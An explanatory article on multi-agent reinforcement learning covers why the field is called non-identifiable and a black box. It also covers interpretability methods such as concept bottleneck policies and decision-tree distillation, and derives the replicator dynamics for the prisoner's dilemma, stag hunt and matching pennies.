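# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning is called non-identifiable and a black box, and which methods make its behaviour predictable

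## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what do the two complaints mean?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. An agent is any program that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) lists traffic control, teams of robots, energy distribution and load balancing among the problems that such systems can model. Designers cannot foresee every situation in these settings, so they let the agents find good behaviour by trial and error.

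Nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly, which leads to two complaints about MARL. The first is that it is non-identifiable, meaning that the trained agents' behaviour is not enough to determine which learning algorithm and settings produced it. The second is that it is a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot understand its internal workings. Both complaints depend on how the agents learn.

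### Learning from rewards

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent searches for a policy, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, or state. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, such as a 70 per cent chance of turning left in a given state. The agent acts, observes the reward and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The algorithm it uses to make these changes is its learning rule.

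The best-known learning rule is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each time it acts, it corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the value estimated from the latest experience and the value previously in the table. The step size $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

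The table does not yet settle what the agent does. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether it had underrated the others, so it has to explore. One common method, softmax choice, gives every action a probability that rises with its estimate:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

$\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 2.5 and 3. The agent takes the worse action 38 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.1, and nearly half the time at 10. Step size, discount factor and temperature are learning parameters, numbers that the designer sets before training begins.

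A single agent using Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and the step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Tuyls and Nowé (2005) stress in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the guarantee no longer holds once that property fails.

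### Several agents and three small games

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) defines it by five elements: a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. Rewards and transitions depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at a given step. The agents' policies together form the joint policy. The agents may share one goal, have opposed goals, or have partly overlapping goals.

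The simplest case has only one state. The agents choose actions simultaneously, receive their rewards, and repeat the game. A policy is then a probability distribution over actions. With two actions, it can be described by a single number, the probability of choosing one of them. Bloembergen and colleagues illustrate most of their points with three games of this kind. Each cell below gives the payoff of agent A, then that of agent B.

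| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first | A first, B second | A second, B first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Game theorists analyse such games with the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would earn more if both cooperated.

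The stag hunt has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise. If both hunt stag, each earns 4 and would earn only 3 by switching to hare. If both hunt hare, each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching to stag. In a third equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 2/3. Hunting stag then earns $4 \times 2/3 + 1 \times 1/3 = 3$ on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither agent can gain by switching. Hare is the safe choice because its payoff does not depend on what the partner does.

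In matching pennies, agent A wins if the coins match and agent B wins if they differ. Each agent can exploit any pattern in the other's play, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Tuyls and Nowé give the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser −1, which makes the game strictly zero-sum without changing the equilibrium. The change does affect a softmax learner, because doubling the gap between payoffs has the same effect as halving the temperature.

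A Nash equilibrium is a condition on joint policies. It does not specify how agents that start with no knowledge would learn to reach one, or which one they would learn to reach when a game has several.

### The moving target

The most direct way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent learning rule. Each agent is then an independent learner, which treats the other agents as part of its environment. Existing algorithms work without modification, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. A joint-action learner instead keeps estimates for combinations of all the agents' actions. It has to observe what the others do, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has six actions, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

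More information does not always help agents learn. Tuyls and Nowé summarise a comparison in which independent learners did better in one game than agents that could reveal their actions to each other. In other games, independent learning did not guarantee the best equilibrium, and the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the temperature.

The stag hunt illustrates the problem with independent learning. Suppose agent B hunts stag with probability $y$. For agent A, hare is worth 3 and stag is worth $1 + 3y$ on average. If B hunts stag nine times in ten, stag is worth 3.7 to A, so A should hunt stag. If B, which is still learning, starts hunting stag only half the time, stag is worth 2.5 and A should switch to hare. The rules haven't changed, but A's estimate for stag now averages over rewards it earned when B behaved differently. If A switches, stag becomes worth less to B as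 well.

Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Munoz de Cote and co-authors (2017) treat this as the key challenge of multi-agent learning, because each agent is looking for a best response to behaviour that may itself be adapting, so "the learning target moves". For a single agent, the Markov property no longer holds, so the convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply.

Independent learners still perform well in many settings, as Bloembergen and colleagues note, but they lack the guarantee that a single agent has, and in some games their policies never settle. In matching pennies, Bloembergen and colleagues show two simple learners whose policies circle the even mixture of heads and tails without approaching it.

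### Identification, opacity and prediction

The two complaints conflate three questions, which differ in what the person asking already knows. The question of identification arises when someone has a trained policy, or a record of play, and wants to know which learning rule produced it. The question of opacity arises when someone has the trained agents and wants to know what they are doing and why. The question of prediction arises when someone has only the settings, before any training, and wants to know what behaviour they will lead to. The stag hunt can illustrate all three.

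A learning rule, a reward or a parameter is identifiable when the available observations determine it uniquely. Suppose an auditor observes only that two agents hunt hare practically every time. They may be Q-learners with a low temperature that began by choosing evenly. Against a partner that chooses evenly, stag returns 2.5 on average and hare 3, so both agents tend to drift towards hare, which makes stag still less attractive. A learning rule that keeps no table of estimates, and instead raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward it has just earned, tends to drift the same way from the same start. A programmer might also have written "always hunt hare" and trained nothing. The final policy is the same in every case, so it does not identify how the agents came to hunt hare. A record of the whole of training, including its speed and false starts, may distinguish candidates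 that the final policy cannot.

Opacity is hardly a problem in the two-action game, because each policy is one number that anyone can read, but it becomes a problem in larger games. In a grid version of the stag hunt, two agents might see their surroundings as an image, choose their moves with neural networks, and have to reach the stag together. After training, one agent stops beside the stag and stays there until the other arrives. It may be waiting because it has seen its partner approaching, or it may only have learned that standing on that square earns reward. Both explanations fit the same recordings until somebody replaces the partner with one that never comes. Knowing the learning rule does not settle which explanation is right, so even the engineer who wrote all the training code may not know why the agent waits.

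*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2023 thesis, says that multi-agent interpretability is under-investigated, whereas researchers have put considerable effort into understanding the decisions of supervised learning models. It attributes the gap partly to the greater complexity of the multi-agent setting. It adds that individual and joint behaviour can vary drastically with environmental conditions, or even with the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. An explanation of one trained group may therefore not apply to another, even if the same code produced both.

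Prediction can be hard even where there is nothing opaque to read. Suppose a designer gives two Q-learners the two-action stag hunt, with estimates that start near the true payoffs and steps small enough for luck to average out. If both agents come to rest at the same probability $x$ of hunting stag, it has to satisfy

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(2-3x)/\tau}}$$

because stag then pays $1+3x$, hare pays 3, and the softmax formula turns the difference into a probability. At a temperature of 0.3, a pair that begins by hunting stag nine times in ten settles at about 94 per cent. A pair that begins at even odds, with the same temperature, ends up hunting hare almost always. At a temperature of 1 the equation has only one solution, and both pairs slide to hunting stag about one time in five. So much exploration makes each agent too unreliable a partner for the other. Neither the rules of the game nor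 the learning rule has changed between these cases, only a starting point and a parameter.

The arithmetic is this easy because the game has one state and two actions. In larger environments, chance also makes training runs harder to compare. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that practitioners frequently struggle to compare runs, partly because of random exploration, noise in the environment and randomness in the network updates. A designer who changes the temperature and sees a different result may not know whether the temperature caused it.

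### Where the wording comes from

The worry about prediction has the earliest source of the three here, though it was not at first labelled "black box". In their 2005 survey, Tuyls and Nowé argue without using that phrase that researchers need to understand the dynamics of learning and the effect of exploration in multi-agent systems, because the guarantees of single-agent learning fail there. In the same year, Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel wrote in *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* that it was "largely an open question" how to design individual agents that learn to reach good solutions as a collective. They added that learning algorithms are sensitive to their parameter settings even when one agent learns alone, and that the problem is more prevalent when the interactions between agents keep changing.

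Ten years later Bloembergen and colleagues used the phrase itself, writing that a formal link between a simple learning rule and the replicator dynamics "sheds light into the black box of reinforcement learning". The replicator dynamics is an equation from evolutionary game theory for how the share of a successful strategy grows. They expected the link to allow a principled comparison of algorithms and to help with tuning parameters and choosing a learner for a given problem, which are all gains in prediction. They were calling the learning process a black box, and much of their survey deals with small games in which the finished policy is perfectly legible. A reader who knows the phrase from work on neural networks will probably take it to mean opacity, which is a different complaint and calls for different tools.

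In *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, Barfuss (2021) writes that equations of learning have improved the qualitative understanding of collective learning, but that there is confusion over how to interpret them. Barfuss proposes treating them as one level of description among several.

None of these works calls multi-agent reinforcement learning "non-identifiable", and the word does not appear to be an established label for the field. The closest technical use is in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), which considers an outsider who wants to guide learning agents by adding to their rewards without knowing how they learn. The paper defines a set of possible learning rules as identifiable if, roughly, the outsider can work out which one the agents are using within a limited number of steps and with a small chance of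 error. Whether a learning rule can be recovered therefore depends on which alternatives are considered and on whether the observer can intervene or only watch.

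## Why is the behaviour of trained agents hard to read, and what can interpretability methods recover?

Trained agents are hard to read partly because of the form of their policies. In the two-action games, each policy was a single number, but most modern policies are neural networks, which turn an observation into an action through layers of weighted sums. A small network that takes 22 numbers as input, passes them through two layers of 64 units and scores five actions has about 6,000 adjustable weights, and no single weight has to correspond to anything a person would name, such as "my partner is close". *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent agents have thousands to millions of parameters, which people struggle to interpret or verify.

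A single agent's network is just as hard to read, but in a team an action may also make sense only in relation to what the partners do. Niko Grupen's *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* gives an example in which three pursuers chase a faster evader. When each pursuer observed only itself and the evader, the pursuers settled on fixed roles during training, and each approached from its own angle every time. When they also observed each other, they adjusted their angles during the chase. A recording of either team shows agents closing in from different sides. But the team with fixed roles failed once the pursuers had only 80 per cent of the evader's speed, while the team that adjusted still succeeded at 50 per cent.

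Grupen also estimated how strongly one pursuer's action influences what its teammates do next. The adjusting team averaged 0.375 bits per step, and none of the comparison strategies exceeded 0.15. The measure is imperfect because it also rose slightly for pursuers programmed to run straight at the evader and ignore each other. Grupen calls this artefact "phantom coordination".

A reward shared by the whole team also does not show which agents earned it, since an agent that never moves receives as much as a partner that does all the work. In another of Grupen's pursuit experiments, pursuers with a shared reward learned to herd the evader towards one designated teammate, so counting each agent's captures would have credited only that teammate.

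The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, credits each agent with the average reward it adds when it joins a group of teammates, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. A team of ten has 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and the analyst must estimate the reward each would get. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) reports that researchers have applied Shapley values widely to trained teams, but recommends looking for methods that need less computation.

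### Variation between training runs

The random seed can change what a team learns because it affects the network's starting weights and the agents' exploration, and small early differences can grow during training. The best-known measurement comes from single-agent learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a learning rule that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), and a reader could easily have taken them for different algorithms. This single split shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often it does.

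Results also depend on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the same task with networks of the same size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Incomplete reporting is also common in multi-agent research. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. They compared the scores that different papers gave for QMIX, a popular algorithm that trains a team by combining the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. The scores came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls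 one unit. On one map, differences in software version and training length explained part of the variation in scores, but some variation remained after the researchers controlled for these and every other detail the papers mentioned. Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of spread, and those using the StarCraft challenge usually reported about five runs.

The choice of maps could also change the ranking. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft data, which covered four algorithms on 14 maps, and confirmed that QMIX performed best. They then kept only six maps, a number typical of published work, with two easy, two medium and two hard. On these, QMIX no longer beat VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds up the agents' estimates, and VDN needed less experience to learn.

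Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs, with confidence intervals. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) also recommends tuning an algorithm on several seeds and testing it on others, because comparing results from tuned seeds with results from fresh ones is unfair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". It calls for traceable experiments and measured variance, but accepts that two runs may never match bit for bit.

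These measurements are all of scores, but Grupen looked at what individual agents rely on and found that teams can also differ in ways that scores do not show.

### Policies built on named concepts

One way to make a network readable is to force its decisions through quantities that people have already named. Grupen calls the result a concept bottleneck policy. The agent's observation goes into a first network, which estimates a list of concepts, such as the teammate's position or whether a pot contains soup. A second network receives only those estimates and chooses the action:

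$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat c_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, $\hat c_i$ is its list of estimates and $a_i$ is its action. During training the environment supplies the true value of each concept, and the agent minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reward-based loss, $L_C$ is the total error of the concept estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that error. The trained agent shows, at every step, the concept estimates on which it acts.

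The display also makes experiments possible. An analyst can overwrite one estimate $\hat c_j$ with a fixed value $\bar c_j$ while the agents play and measure the loss of reward:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \hat c_j\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \hat c_j \text{ replaced by } \bar c_j\right]$$

If $\Delta_j$ is large, the agent's play depended on that concept.

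Grupen tried this in Collaborative Cooking, a game in which two agents fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup as fast as they can. The kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents could divide the work or each cook alone. Grupen trained ten policies with $\lambda = 0.1$ using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning rule, with each agent learning separately. Each policy then played 100 test games on each of five seeds, with and without the agents' estimates about their teammates.

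In one pair, the first agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the second carried dishes to and from it. Overwriting each agent's estimates about the other made the reward collapse. In another pair, each agent worked on its own side of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not reduce the reward. The same training set-up had produced both pairs, and both could complete the task.

Grupen next overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time to find out which ones the cooperating pair used. Only the direction the teammate was facing mattered. This was strange, because the teammate's position or what it was carrying would seem more useful.

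Grupen tested whether this result was an artifact of the method, since a network may fail simply because it receives a value that was absent from its training. The test replaced each agent's orientation estimate with the one it produced most often, and also with versions of that estimate rotated to the other compass directions. The reward fell in every case. Grupen also trained new agents without orientation among their concepts, and those agents came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Grupen reads this as evidence that trained agents rely on narrow conventions, which may be one reason they often fail with unfamiliar partners.

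A second threat to faithfulness is leakage, where the first network encodes extra information in its concept estimates. For example, the exact decimals of an estimate labelled "position" could also carry information about something else. To test for this, Grupen replaced every estimate with the true value from the environment in another game, Clean Up, which should remove any extra information. The reward dropped very slightly, so some leakage probably exists, but the agents keep most of their performance when they receive the true concept values.

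Making the policies readable reduced reward little in these games as long as $\lambda$ was small. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the concept policies matched ordinary PPO. Above 0.75 they did worse, and at 5 or more they earned no reward except in the simplest kitchen, because training favoured accurate estimates over the task.

The method can also expose an idle agent. Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself, including its position and orientation, reasoning that no agent can do useful work without them. When both agents were working, the reward fell sharply. When one agent stood still for the whole game, overwriting its estimates did not change the reward. For a pair between these extremes, the reward fell slightly. Grupen also checked the method in a kitchen divided by an impassable counter, where the agents must rely on each other because they have to pass items across.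 As expected, overwriting the agents' estimates about their teammates brought the reward close to zero for every policy.

A drop in reward after an intervention on teammate concepts is stronger evidence of coordination than an unchanged reward is of independence. Grupen reasonably concludes from an unchanged reward that the agents are not using signals from each other, but a team can coordinate without such signals. The pursuers with fixed roles never observed their teammates. A team like that would appear independent under this intervention, although its members had plainly adapted to each other during training.

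Other researchers have used concepts to correct agents as well as to interpret them. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert can inspect an agent's concept estimates while it acts and replace the wrong ones. These corrections recovered some of the performance that policies lost when they were transferred from simulation to reality. The paper also reports that small changes in one agent's performance can greatly affect how the whole team coordinates.

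When each agent sees only part of the scene, two agents may form different versions of the same concept. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) addresses this by adding a component that aligns concepts across the team. It reports strong performance and coherent concepts in a foraging game and two versions of the StarCraft challenge. As in Grupen's work, the network must include the concept layer from the start, so the method does not explain a team already trained without one.

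### Decision trees distilled from a trained team

A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as "is the first target to my left?", that ends in an action. A tree with at most six tests per decision has at most 64 endings, few enough for a person to check every one. Milani and colleagues developed two methods that turn a trained team of networks into decision trees, one per agent. The methods take as input the trained policies, their estimates of how good each action is, and a simulator.

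Both methods build on VIPER, an earlier procedure for single agents. The current tree plays the game, and the trained network supplies the action it would have chosen in each state the tree reached. The procedure adds these examples to a growing dataset and fits the next tree from it. The tree generates the states because a tree trained only on the network's expert play would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After many rounds, the procedure keeps the tree that performed best.

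The examples do not all count equally. In MAVIPER, the more elaborate of the two methods, the weight of a situation $x$ for agent $i$ is

$$\ell_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(x, \pi_i^*(x), a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\right]$$

where $\pi_i^*$ is the trained network's policy and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, over which the formula averages. The weight is the difference between acting as the network would and acting as badly as possible. If the values are 10 and 9.8, the choice hardly matters and the weight is 0.2. If they are 10 and 2, the weight is 8, and the procedure samples that situation 40 times as often. A small tree can then spend its few tests where mistakes are expensive.

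The simpler method, IVIPER, distils each agent separately into a decision tree while its partners remain networks. MAVIPER grows a team's trees together, one level at a time. At each step it predicts how the other agents' finished trees will act and discards examples in which too few of them would act correctly, on the reasoning that one agent's correct move helps little if its partners choose wrongly.

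Milani and colleagues tested both methods in three simple simulated worlds. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which is the real one. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The networks came from MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent access to the others' observations and actions during training but not afterwards. The team ran each tree-learning method with ten seeds and maximum tree depths of two, four and six, and evaluated the results over 100 episodes. They compared the methods with a tree that imitates recorded expert play and one that estimates the value of actions directly.

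Two ratios compare the decision trees' performance with that of the original networks. The individual ratio is the team's performance when one agent uses its tree, divided by the team's performance when every agent uses its original network. The joint ratio is the same, except that the whole team uses trees. With trees of depth six, MAVIPER kept the individual ratio above 0.75 in every environment, and so did IVIPER, except for the adversary in physical deception.

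The two methods differed more clearly when whole teams switched to trees. MAVIPER's defenders outperformed all the others. In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER was significantly better at every depth, while IVIPER at depths four and six did no better than plain imitation. In predator-prey, MAVIPER was significantly better than IVIPER in only two of the six combinations of team and depth. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's depth-four defenders succeeded 33 per cent of the time, and MAVIPER's succeeded 44 percentage points more often. When Milani and colleagues removed either the prediction step or the new weighting, the defenders did worse, especially as a team.

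These ratios measure how well the trees play, not how closely they follow the networks. Milani and colleagues point out that a ratio can exceed 1 for this reason. A tree could match a network's score with a different strategy, and the ratios would not show the difference. This is not a problem for a designer who intends to use the trees themselves, as Milani and colleagues do, because there is then no network to explain. Someone who keeps the networks and uses the trees to understand them would need to test separately how often the two choose the same action, especially where the choice matters.

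The inputs also made the trees easier to interpret. Agents received short lists of numbers, and in predator-prey the team reduced most relative positions to their signs, so a test could check whether something was to the left or the right. Grupen notes that tree-based methods had not yet been extended to problems with complex observations such as images. A test on the brightness of one pixel would mean little to a reader, even in a very small tree.

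### Looking inside a trained network

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet argue for a third approach, which they call direct interpretability. It analyses the internal workings of an already trained network, without a concept layer or replacement policy. They argue that models designed to be readable often lose performance, are hard to scale, and can miss behaviour that emerges between agents. Grupen's concept policies are a counterexample on performance, although only in small games.

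The direct methods can help explain why the agent in the grid version of the stag hunt waits beside the stag. Relevance propagation takes the score for one action, such as "stay", and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. The result is a map that assigns each part of the input image a share of the score. If much of the relevance falls on the partner, the agent may be waiting for it. To check this, an analyst can erase the partner from the image and see whether the decision changes.

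Activation patching intervenes on the network to find which layers affect a decision. The analyst runs the network on two images, one with the partner approaching and one without it, and records the internal values, or activations. If copying one layer's activations from the second run into the first changes the action from staying to leaving, that layer carries information the decision depends on. The method locates this information but does not identify what it represents, and the result applies to the pair of images the analyst chose.

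A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of an agent's network from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. People can try to label each feature by looking at the situations that activate it; for example, one might be active whenever a partner is near. A good reconstruction does not prove that the label is right or that the agent uses the feature, so the analyst still has to switch the feature off and watch what the agent does.

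Poupart and colleagues present these methods mainly as opportunities. Their paper contains no experiments, and they describe its research directions as speculative. The table compares the earlier work they cite with their proposals for groups of agents.

| Direct method | Earlier use cited by Poupart and colleagues | Proposed use with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Finding decisions based on spurious correlations | Dividing credit among the members of a team |
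| Interventions on activations | Locating and editing what a model has stored | Working out what learned messages mean to the agents that receive them |
| Sparse autoencoders | Finding readable features in language models | Grouping agents that play similar roles |
| Circuit discovery, which traces the components behind a capability | Explaining how a network does addition | Isolating the part of a shared network that chooses actions |
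| Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations | Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself | Following skills as they appear or disappear during training |
| Activation steering, which adds a direction to the activations | Making one agent favour different goals | Making a swarm more cooperative or spreading its goals |

Most of the methods that Poupart and colleagues describe as already in use on trained multi-agent systems are of other kinds, including Shapley values, measures of how much the agents' policies differ, concept prediction and tree extraction. Researchers have also used learned representations to decide which agents should share a network.

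Agents built on language models raise the same problem. They can exchange messages in ordinary English, so an observer can read everything they tell each other but cannot tell which part of a message changed the recipient's next action. Poupart and colleagues suggest a version of relevance propagation designed for language models, which would mark the words that influenced an agent's decision. This is also a proposal, and the marked words would need the same kind of test as the marked parts of an image.

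Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that testing is the weak point of interpretability methods. Nobody has a list of correct explanations to score a method against. Some methods produce convincing pictures that turn out to be misleading, and many of the measures are poor predictors of what a model will do. For example, a linear probe can show that a network's activations contain the partner's position even if the agent never uses that information. Poupart and colleagues call for standard evaluation methods, including tests in situations unlike those in training.

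### From one agent to the group

The main objection to all these methods is that a readable account of one agent need not explain what the group does. The decision trees provide some of the clearest evidence. Milani and colleagues examined which inputs mattered most to the two defenders in physical deception and found that, under IVIPER, both focused mainly on the real target. Each tree is small enough to read and performs acceptably beside an expert partner, but two of them together tend to leave the decoy uncovered, which shows the adversary where to go. A reader can find this failure only by comparing the two trees.

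One response is to explain the agents as a group. MAVIPER does this by growing the trees together, and its defenders usually divided the targets among themselves, with one following each. A reader can see this division of labour by comparing the trees, but the original networks may have shared the work differently.

Grupen instead leaves the trained agents in place and studies how disturbances spread among them. In Clean Up, agents earn reward by harvesting fruit, but the fruit grows only if somebody cleans a polluted river. When Grupen intervened on the agents' concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together. The two agents also stood idle more often and moved closer to each other. This suggested that they had been working as a pair.

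To test it, Grupen recorded how every intervention affected the rewards of all the agents. Grupen then used the lasso, a statistical method, to express each intervention's effects as a combination of the effects of as few other interventions as possible, and to link interventions with similar effects. Agent 1's concepts about agent 2 were not linked to agent 2's concepts about agent 1. Two of agent 1's own concepts, the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4, were strongly linked. The same link appeared when Grupen used distances or idle time instead of rewards.

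The recordings showed that agent 4 regularly left the fruit to clean the river, and that agent 1 used agent 4's orientation and the state of the pollution to decide when to move in and eat. When Grupen disturbed either concept, agent 1 lost its way and collided with agent 2. The apparent partnership was accidental, and agent 1 actually depended on agent 4, which the first analysis had not singled out.

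Capture the Flag gave a similar result during training. When the red team began to win, Grupen lowered the reward by disturbing one red agent's estimates about itself, its own flag and the opposing attacker. Disturbing its teammate's estimates about either flag or any player also lowered the reward. Grupen inferred that the first agent was defending and the second attacking, and recordings of their play confirmed it.

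These results show that interventions can recover facts about a group that no single policy contains. They also depended on an analyst who watched the recordings, since a link in the graph means only that two disturbances had similar effects. Testing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. If an agent can use either its partner's orientation or what the partner is carrying, removing just one may do no harm, and both will wrongly appear unimportant. Grupen's cooking agents switched to a different signal when trained without orientation, which suggests that such substitutes are available. Testing combinations would reveal them, but five agents with 20 concepts each already allow 100 single interventions and 4,950 pairs.

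## How can equations predict what learning agents will do?

Interpretability methods need a trained team to work on. In small games, equations can predict what agents will do before training, when a designer has chosen only the game and the settings. Chance makes single training runs erratic, but the average change in a policy is much easier to calculate than any particular change. If every update is small, the random variation largely cancels out over many updates, and the policy stays close to a smooth path that follows the average. Researchers call the equations for such paths learning dynamics.

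### From Cross learning to the replicator dynamics

The derivation is simplest for Cross learning, a rule from 1973 that keeps no estimates of value. The agent stores only its policy, and each reward shifts probability towards the action that earned it. Let $x_i$ be the probability of action $i$, let $r$ be a reward between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent has just taken action $j$. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

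$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + \alpha r(1-x_i) & \text{if } i=j\\ x_i-\alpha r x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an agent chooses heads at even odds, earns a reward of 1 and has a step size of 0.1, it will choose heads with probability 0.55 on its next turn. A reward of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, so the rule never punishes an action directly. A poor action becomes less likely only because the agent earns more when it takes the others.

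To find the average change, write $E_i$ for the average reward of action $i$ against the partner's current policy. With probability $x_i$ the agent takes action $i$, which raises $x_i$ by $\alpha E_i(1-x_i)$ on average. With probability $x_j$ it takes some other action $j$, which lowers $x_i$ by $\alpha E_j x_i$. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_i] = \alpha x_i(1-x_i)E_i - \alpha x_i\sum_{j\neq i}x_jE_j = \alpha x_i\Big[E_i-\sum_j x_jE_j\Big]$$

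The last sum is the agent's average reward under its current policy. An action's probability therefore tends to rise when the action earns more than that average and fall when it earns less.

The remaining step is to let $\alpha$ shrink towards zero. Measure time so that one unit contains $1/\alpha$ plays. Over one unit the average changes add up to an amount that does not depend on $\alpha$. The random deviations partly cancel, and what is left of them is of the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 0.1 for a step size of 0.01 and about 0.01 for a step size of 0.0001. In the limit only the average change remains. For two agents with policies $x$ and $y$ and payoff matrices $A$ and $B$, it is

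$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x^{\top}Ay\right], \qquad \dot y_i = y_i\left[(x^{\top}B)_i - x^{\top}By\right]$$

The dot stands for the rate of change, $(Ay)_i$ is the first agent's average reward for action $i$, and $x^{\top}Ay$ is its average reward overall.

These are the replicator dynamics. In biology, $x_i$ is the share of a population that belongs to type $i$. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a simple learning model leads to the same equations, with a single agent's probabilities in place of the population's shares. They presented this result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

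The proof assumes a game with one state, rewards between 0 and 1, and vanishingly small steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics over any fixed, finite stretch of time. A designer who wants the prediction to hold for longer may need smaller steps, and the theorem does not guarantee where a learner with a given step size will eventually end up.

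### Predicted and simulated paths in the three games

When each agent has two actions, one probability describes its policy and the equations become short. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents A and B take the first action, which is cooperate, stag or heads depending on the game. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes only the speed of the predicted path, so the payoffs can stay as they are in the original table.

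| Game | Change in A's policy, $\dot x$ | Change in B's policy, $\dot y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $-x(1-x)(1+y)$ | $-y(1-y)(1+x)$ |
| Stag hunt | $x(1-x)(3y-2)$ | $y(1-y)(3x-2)$ |
| Matching pennies | $x(1-x)(2y-1)$ | $y(1-y)(1-2x)$ |

In the prisoner's dilemma both rates are negative for any pair of mixed policies, so cooperation declines from every such starting point.

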